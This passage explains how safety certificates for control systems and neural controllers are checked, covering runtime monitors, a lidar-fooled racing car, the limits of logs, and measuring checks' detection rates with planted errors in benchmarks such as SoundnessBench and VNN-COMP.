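The new recording must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. Lützow and colleagues fitted six uncertainty bounds to six recordings from a test bench for car brakes. The resulting model also contained two recordings that they had held back, but the formula guarantees only a 14% probability that it will contain a new one. Raising that to 99% with six bounds would take 599 recordings. The researchers acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests with more varied inputs.

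### Monitors derived from a proof

The residual check can also run while the system operates. The right formula is easy to write for the small loop, but in a larger model it is easy to forget a condition. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to derive the checks from a verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate, and that ModelPlex tests the model's adequacy for the current run.

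Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f. The flow may be at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. The derivation begins with the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one. The prover simplifies this statement as far as it can, and whatever it cannot prove in advance becomes the check. If x⁺ is the new level and t the time since the last decision, the result is:

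- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f × t
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

If m is 10 litres, ε is one second and the level is 9.6 litres, the controller may choose a flow of up to 0.4 litres per second. If it chooses 0.3 and the level one second later is 9.95 instead of 9.9, the second condition fails while the tank is still below its limit. A monitor that tested only whether x exceeds m would react after the tank had overflowed.

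For the small loop, the same derivation gives the residual check, |x(t+1) − 0.9x(t)| ≤ 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a run begins in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive states passes the check, the current state is safe.

The check on past states can come too late, because the first reading that fails it may already show an unsafe state. ModelPlex therefore has two other monitors. The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces a forbidden command with one that the proof allows. The prediction monitor tests whether the current command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check, assuming that the plant deviates from the model by no more than a stated amount. Without such a limit, no monitor can guarantee what happens between two readings.

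Readings from real sensors would almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + f × t exactly, so this monitor would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer avoid this by including clock drift, sensor error and actuator disturbance in the model before they derive the checks. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. The added tolerance also makes the monitor miss real deviations of the same size as the errors it allows.

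### Checking a neural certificate during a run

ModelPlex needs a finished proof, but verifying a large neural certificate can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify only the part of the certificate that matters for the current run. Their monitor for ReLU barrier functions repeats these steps at every observation:

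1. Compute a lookahead region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen number of steps. This requires the plant model and the limits on the commands, but not the controller itself.
2. If the region does not touch the unsafe set, wait for the next observation.
3. Otherwise, pick an unsafe state in the region and find where the line between it and the current state crosses the boundary of the certified set.
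4. Check the barrier conditions in the linear piece of the network at that point. Continue to neighbouring pieces, which differ in the activity of one neuron, as long as they overlap the lookahead region.
5. If a condition fails, issue a warning and switch to a fallback controller.

The search along the boundary resembles Ren and colleagues' method but stops at the edge of the lookahead region. Henzinger and colleagues prove that as long as the monitor gives no warning, the certificate's conditions hold along the run up to a chosen time h ahead. To allow for computing time, the region must extend two observation intervals beyond h, and each check must finish within one interval.

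They tested the monitor on a model of a satellite that approaches another one and must stay within its line of sight. The state has six variables, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. The table shows how many of 323 runs from random starting states led to a warning, along with the result of verifying the whole certificate with the tool SEEV:

| Certificate network | Full verification | Warnings, 40 steps ahead | Warnings, 200 steps ahead |
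|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

For the third network, the monitor found faults in a certificate that the full verifier could not decide. The published figures for this network contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which changes the overall conclusion. At 200 steps, the runs with and without a warning add up to 306 instead of 323. The text also reports no violations for short horizons, although the results list five at 40 steps.

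A warning means that a condition fails somewhere in the lookahead region, possibly at a state the run never visits, so it does not imply that the run was about to become unsafe. With a lookahead of 200 steps, the region covers every state the satellite could reach within 20 seconds, which explains why warnings become so common. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many of the runs with warnings would have ended in the unsafe set.

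The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well below the 100-millisecond interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and a few could be too slow even when the average is low. Henzinger and colleagues expect the monitor to have more work near the edge of the certified set, where it has more pieces of the network to check.

After a warning, safety depends on whether the fallback controller can keep the system safe from the state in which it takes over, and the monitor does not check this. Henzinger and colleagues concede that the fallback controller may react too late if the system is already close to an unsafe state, and they do not report testing one. The lookahead region comes from the plant model, so the satellite can leave the region without a warning if a real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. The monitor should therefore run alongside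 a residual check.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

These monitors also need correct information about the state. An early experiment shows what can happen when a certified controller depends on a sensor that the model idealises. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, through a hallway with right-angled turns. Each network received 21 distances from a lidar, a laser sensor, and returned a steering angle. The model calculated each distance exactly from the positions of the car and the walls.

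The verifier, Verisig, had to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from every starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide. It succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers. For the other five, Verisig crashed or was still running when the team stopped it after ten hours.

The team then drove all twelve controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Each made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unchanged. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision (DDPG and TD3 are two reinforcement-learning algorithms):

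| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway because the lidar reported open space where there was a wall when its beams bounced off reflective surfaces. The proofs were about a car whose lidar never does this, so they could be correct and still not apply to the real car. Some beams still failed after the team covered the surfaces, and these faults also caused crashes.

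In the covered hallway, the verified controllers avoided a collision in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. These figures do not show that verification made a difference, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude from these runs that it is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. The test was also more lenient than the proof, because a car that passed within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it counted as safe even though it had violated the verified requirement.

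After seeing the faulty scans, the team reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five beams near the turn. With those beams missing, the controller that had crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway was safe in 24% of the simulated runs, while two of the TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. Simulation could show the failure, but only after the team had learned from real scans which fault to simulate. The team did not manage to train a controller that coped with the fault.

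Later work modeled the sensor more realistically. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform random noise to each distance, but this still differs from a beam that misses a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses real scans in which the reflected beams appear as gaps, and treats the gaps as adversarial noise.

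### What logs leave out

A log covers only the states the system visited. In *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, Althoff (2023) describes the goal of a conformance check as transferring verification results to all previous observations, which does not establish that the results hold for future ones.

A long log of ordinary operation could pass every check even though the loop is unsafe. In the small loop, suppose the real actuator cannot deliver a command larger than 0.5. While |x| stays below 0.5, the loop behaves exactly like the model and every residual is within the bound. Random pushes rarely take the state that far, since its long-run standard deviation is only 0.13. But under a constant push of 0.1, the state passes 0.5 at step 7. From then on, the controller can pull it back by only 0.05 per step, so it rises by 0.05 per step without limit.

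The same problem is worse in logs recorded under a different controller. Suppose an older controller used u = −5x. With the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t), the loop was x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), and no permitted disturbance could take the state beyond 0.2. Its logs contain no data on the states between 0.2 and 1, which the certified controller can reach.

Such logs can still be useful if they include the commands, because the disturbance can then be calculated as w(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) − 0.1u(t). Suppose the old log contains sixteen full pushes in a row. The state stayed below 0.2 at the time, but it reaches 0.815 when the certified controller is simulated with the same pushes, which refutes the certificate |x| ≤ 0.8.

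This reuse assumes that the disturbance would have been the same under the new controller, which is reasonable for wind but not for another driver who reacts to the car. The assumption also fails if the inferred disturbance includes effects of the old controller. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain of the pressure controller and recorded a new run. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed, although that model had contained all eight earlier recordings. They had to enlarge the model to include the new run.

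Timing errors can look like disturbances. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) includes a timestamp with every data point in its test cases, which helps to detect missing records. Suppose the small loop moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595 under permitted pushes of 0.1, but the middle record is lost. Anyone who treats the remaining two as consecutive will calculate a disturbance of 0.145 and wrongly reject the model. Timestamps can also be inaccurate, and at the racing car's top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, a clock error of 10 milliseconds shifts the position by 2.4 centimetres.

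The check is even less precise when the log omits some of the system's state variables. Suppose a log contains a vehicle's position every 0.1 seconds, accurate to one centimetre, but not its speed. Calculating the acceleration takes three consecutive positions, and their errors can shift the result by up to 4 metres per second squared, so smaller disturbances cannot be detected reliably. Using positions one second apart reduces the maximum error to 0.04 metres per second squared, but the result is an average over about two seconds, in which a short, strong gust may hardly show.

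## How can one tell whether a check would have caught a false certificate?

A clean result is informative only if the check would probably have found a violation had the certificate been false. Testers can measure this by planting an error that they know makes a certificate false, then running the check on it many times. The share of runs that find a violation is the check's detection rate for that error.

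### Planted errors in the small loop

In the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.1, the true bound on |x| is 1, so any claim that |x| never exceeds a smaller number c is false. Suppose a check draws 50 constant values of w uniformly at random from the permitted range and simulates a long run with each. A constant value p drives the state towards 10p, so a single run disproves the claim with probability 1 − c, and at least one of the 50 does with probability 1 − c⁵⁰.

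| False bound c | Detection rate, 1 push | Detection rate, 50 pushes | Pushes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 99.999% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

A clean result from 50 pushes practically rules out a true success rate as low as 0.8 but is only weak evidence against one of 0.99. Suppose an engineer initially thinks a certificate has a 50% chance of containing a particular error and is otherwise correct. If the check detects that error 92% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of the error to about 7%. If the detection rate is 39%, the probability falls only to 38%.

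The detection rate depends on every setting of the check. With runs of 30 steps, the rate for the false bound of 0.95 drops from 92% to 33%. The check can't catch the false bound of 0.99 at all, because 30 full pushes take the state only to 0.958. The rate also depends on the loop. In the flipped loop, where 0.9 becomes −0.9, the same check never catches the false bound of 0.8. Testers therefore have to plant errors in the loop they want to certify.

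A tester can give the check a claim known to be false and see how often it finds a violation. Nobody knows the true limit of a typical neural controller, but any recorded run can supply such a claim. If a car reached a speed of 48.3 in one run, the claim that it never exceeds 48 is false. The tester then runs the check on that claim several times without using the recorded run. If the check finds a violation in 20 of 20 repeats, its detection rate for this error is at least 86% with 95% confidence. The rate may be lower for errors that no search has found yet, because those are probably harder to find.

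*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses the same measure to compare falsification tools. It runs N independent searches of equal size and defines the falsification rate as K/N, where K is the number of searches that find a violating test. A failed search provides very little information, according to *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), and a falsification rate measured on planted errors adds to that information.

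### A perfect score that nobody could check

Verifiers need this kind of test too. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and the verifier Marabou reported proving them all. Its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

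The competition relies on tools to expose each other's errors. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If nobody produces one, a false proof earns full points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images for which a gradient attack found a counterexample, so the remaining 200 problems offered almost no chance of exposing a false proof. Marabou's proofs were invalid, but the properties may be true. In 2025 the best tool proved 125 of the 200.

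### How SoundnessBench hides counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a set of problems with known counterexamples that attacks do not find. Each problem concerns a small classifier with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two classes. The property to prove is that the class stays the same throughout a box around a given point. They make each network as follows:

1. Pick 20 random points, and plan a counterexample in the boxes around ten of them.
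2. Place each planned counterexample near a corner of its box, with every input at 98% to 100% of the maximum change.
3. Train the network to give the wrong class at these places, but only by a small margin.
4. During the same training, attack all 20 boxes with projected gradient descent (PGD), and train the network to classify the inputs that the attack finds correctly.
5. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. Discard every planted problem in which an attack finds a counterexample.

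The small margin in step 3 matters because a network that is wrong by a large margin at one point gives the attack a clear slope to follow. In tests on the simplest convolutional design, at most about one in ten counterexamples stayed hidden without this limit, compared with six to ten out of ten with it. Step 4 works only if training includes inputs from earlier attacks. When the network trained on only the newest attack inputs, none of the counterexamples stayed hidden, because each correction tended to undo previous ones. Keeping the inputs from the last 300 rounds solved this.

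The result is 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, plus 260 ordinary problems that keep developers from assuming that every property is false. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction.

### Bugs found in three verifiers

A verifier that proves any of the 206 false properties has a bug. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, and three of these tools produced false proofs.

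α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of values with their mean. Both tools use the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the distance between neighbouring patches always equals their width. Its developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who had used one of these verifiers to confirm the other's result would have gained nothing, because both had the same fault.

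The 2023 version of Marabou, which had the perfect score in the competition, reported 29 of 30 false properties as proved, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs. But on the networks with average pooling, they did not prove any of the ordinary properties either, so the absence of false proofs there is little evidence that they are sound.

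Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug must be before the benchmark reveals it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input box and the bounds computed inside the network, then ran both tools on four networks. Shrinking the box by more than 2% cuts out the planted counterexample, but the first false proofs appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network. With less shrinkage, the tools probably ran out of time before completing a proof. In a second experiment, the tools randomly skipped some of the smaller boxes into which they split a problem, and no false proof appeared until they skipped at least 38% of them. On these networks, the benchmark therefore catches large bugs but can miss smaller ones.

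### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP 2025 included 50 problems based on this work, all with counterexamples. The organisers scored the results in two ways. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property when the organisers run it on their own hardware. The other rule also allows a counterexample that misses by up to one millionth.

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | False proofs | Points, strict rule | Points, with tolerance |
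|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Under the strict rule, NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for 30 proofs of properties that the designers had made false. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because rounding differs between machines, so a counterexample found on one may fail on another. They plan to explore treating the known answers as ground truth in such cases. A planted violation should therefore be much larger than any rounding error, though a larger violation is easier for an attack to find.

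α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weak evidence that it would find unfamiliar errors, because its team had proposed the problems and knew how the counterexamples were hidden. In the original experiments, the tool had missed most of the counterexamples.

The competition results also show how often a search can miss violations that exist. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones and can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. In a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and refuted the other 647. SobolBox found violations of only 215 of those 647 (33%). With the tolerance applied, the organisers counted 403 of SobolBox's answers as wrong.

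All these problems test networks alone, without a plant, a disturbance or a sequence of time steps, so their detection rates do not apply to checks of a closed loop. The set closest to such a check, cersyve, combines the plant model, the controller and a safety certificate in one network, so that a verifier can check the certificate's conditions. α,β-CROWN proved six of the set's certificates and refuted six. NeuralSAT, PyRAT and SobolBox also refuted all six false ones, while NNV refuted three. Nobody had hidden these errors, and sampling was enough to find them, so the results are little evidence of whether the tools would catch errors that are harder to find.

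### When the falsifier helped with training

Some methods train a controller on counterexamples from a falsifier until the falsifier finds no more. A clean result from the same falsifier is then weak evidence for the certificate, because training stops only when the falsifier finds no counterexamples.

The small loop shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a learner starts with the bound 0.8, tests it with batches of 50 random constant pushes, and after each batch raises the bound to the largest |x| seen. After ten batches the bound is typically about 0.998, which is still false. An eleventh batch brings the total to 550 pushes, and the largest is equally likely to be in any batch, so the chance that the new batch exceeds the bound is only 1 in 11. The falsifier caught the original error almost every time, but it now misses the remaining error 91% of the time. A search that tries a full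 push from 0.998 finds the error immediately, because the push leads to 0.9982.

SoundnessBench shows that something similar can happen with neural networks. Training against PGD left real counterexamples that even a much stronger PGD attack did not find. But that training was designed to preserve them. Ordinary training is not, and it may remove the violations altogether, in which case the later clean result is correct. The benchmark proves that hidden violations are possible but not that they are common, and it applies to controllers only by analogy. The analogy is closer for learners that keep all their earlier counterexamples, such as the one by Peruffo and colleagues, because the benchmark's training hid counterexamples by remembering past attacks.

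The more direct evidence is incomplete. Teuber and colleagues' Zeppelin controller never crashed in tests with the kind of random turbulence used in its training, yet verification found it potentially unsafe. This is a real controller, but the tests sampled disturbances at random instead of using a directed search. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP were trained against PGD attacks in the kind of regions that the verifiers later checked, yet 647 of the 1,080 properties were still false. Kaulen and colleagues do not report how many of these violations a new PGD attack would have missed.

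None of these experiments trained a controller with one falsifier and then counted the faults that the falsifier missed but another method found. Teams that attack a controller during training and verify it afterwards could easily get this count by rerunning the attack on every certificate that the verifier refutes.

### Synthetic models for falsification tools

Falsification tools have a benchmark of this kind as well. In 2025 the yearly falsification competition added five models, SB1 to SB5, made with a program called FalBenchGen. FalBenchGen trains a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, on input and output signals generated for a chosen requirement. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes the purpose as testing the strength of falsification methods. Each network stands in for a complete system and turns one or two input signals into one or two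 outputs over 24 seconds. The inputs may change only every six seconds, so a tool chooses at most eight numbers.

Khandait and colleagues report the following numbers of successful trials out of ten for 2025:

| Model | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| SB2 | 0 | 0 | no result | 0 |
| SB3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| SB4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| SB5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

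The higher rates need some qualification. FlexiFal averaged between 4,000 and 7,000 simulations for SB1, SB4 and SB5, although the limit was 1,500. ATheNA again used search rules that its team had written for each model, such as keeping the input high for 12 seconds and then low for six on SB5. A tester with an unfamiliar controller has no such rules, so ForeSee's rates are probably more realistic.

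If ForeSee's true detection rate on SB5 is 20%, one search that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists, but ten independent searches would find a violation 89% of the time. The 20% figure is uncertain because it comes from two successes in ten trials, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Another tool may do far better on the same model. Khandait and colleagues reported in 2026 that CRLFal found a violation of SB5 in all ten trials, after nine simulations on average.

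Violations of a simple requirement can still be hard to find. SB1 has the simplest requirement, that the output stays below 20, but it was among the hardest to violate.

No tool found a violation of SB2 in either year. In a violation, the output must be at most 90 at some moment and then stay at 50 or above for six seconds. The competition reports give no input that does this, so the tools may have missed a violation, or the trained network may not have one. Researchers can use a planted error to measure a detection rate only if its designer has stored a counterexample and confirmed it on the finished model, as Zhou and colleagues did.

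### An order of checks

The following order starts with the checks that usually need the least computation:

1. Search for single steps that break a condition of the certificate, using gradients and many starting points near the edge of the certified set.
2. Search for complete runs that violate the certificate or enter the unsafe set. Use several signal shapes, including one that can change at every step.
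3. Simulate random runs that resemble real operation. Fix their number in advance and calculate the resulting bound on the failure rate.
4. Confirm every violation at full precision with a smaller solver step. If it only just crosses the limit, compute guaranteed bounds.
5. Run a held-out falsifier, meaning one that played no part in training the controller or choosing the certificate. It should preferably search in a different way. If its counterexamples go into further training, the next version needs a new held-out falsifier.
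6. Plant errors of several kinds and sizes, such as a bound that is slightly too low, a disturbance limit that is too small or a missing condition. Run the earlier checks on them with unchanged settings, and include some correct certificates to reveal false alarms. If a detection rate is too low, increase the number of runs or change the search, then repeat the checks on the real certificate.

Planted errors cannot reveal a fault that the verifier and the checks share, such as a wrong model file that both of them load.

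The published result should include the versions of the controller and certificate, the permitted signals, the number and length of the runs, and the tools used in training. It should also list each planted error with its detection rate and number of trials, and any undecided cases. For the small loop, a tester might write: "We simulated 50 random constant pushes for 200 steps each and found no violation. In 100 repeats, the same check caught a planted bound of 0.95 in 92 cases and one of 0.99 in 39." A reader can then see that the certified bound could easily be 1% too low.
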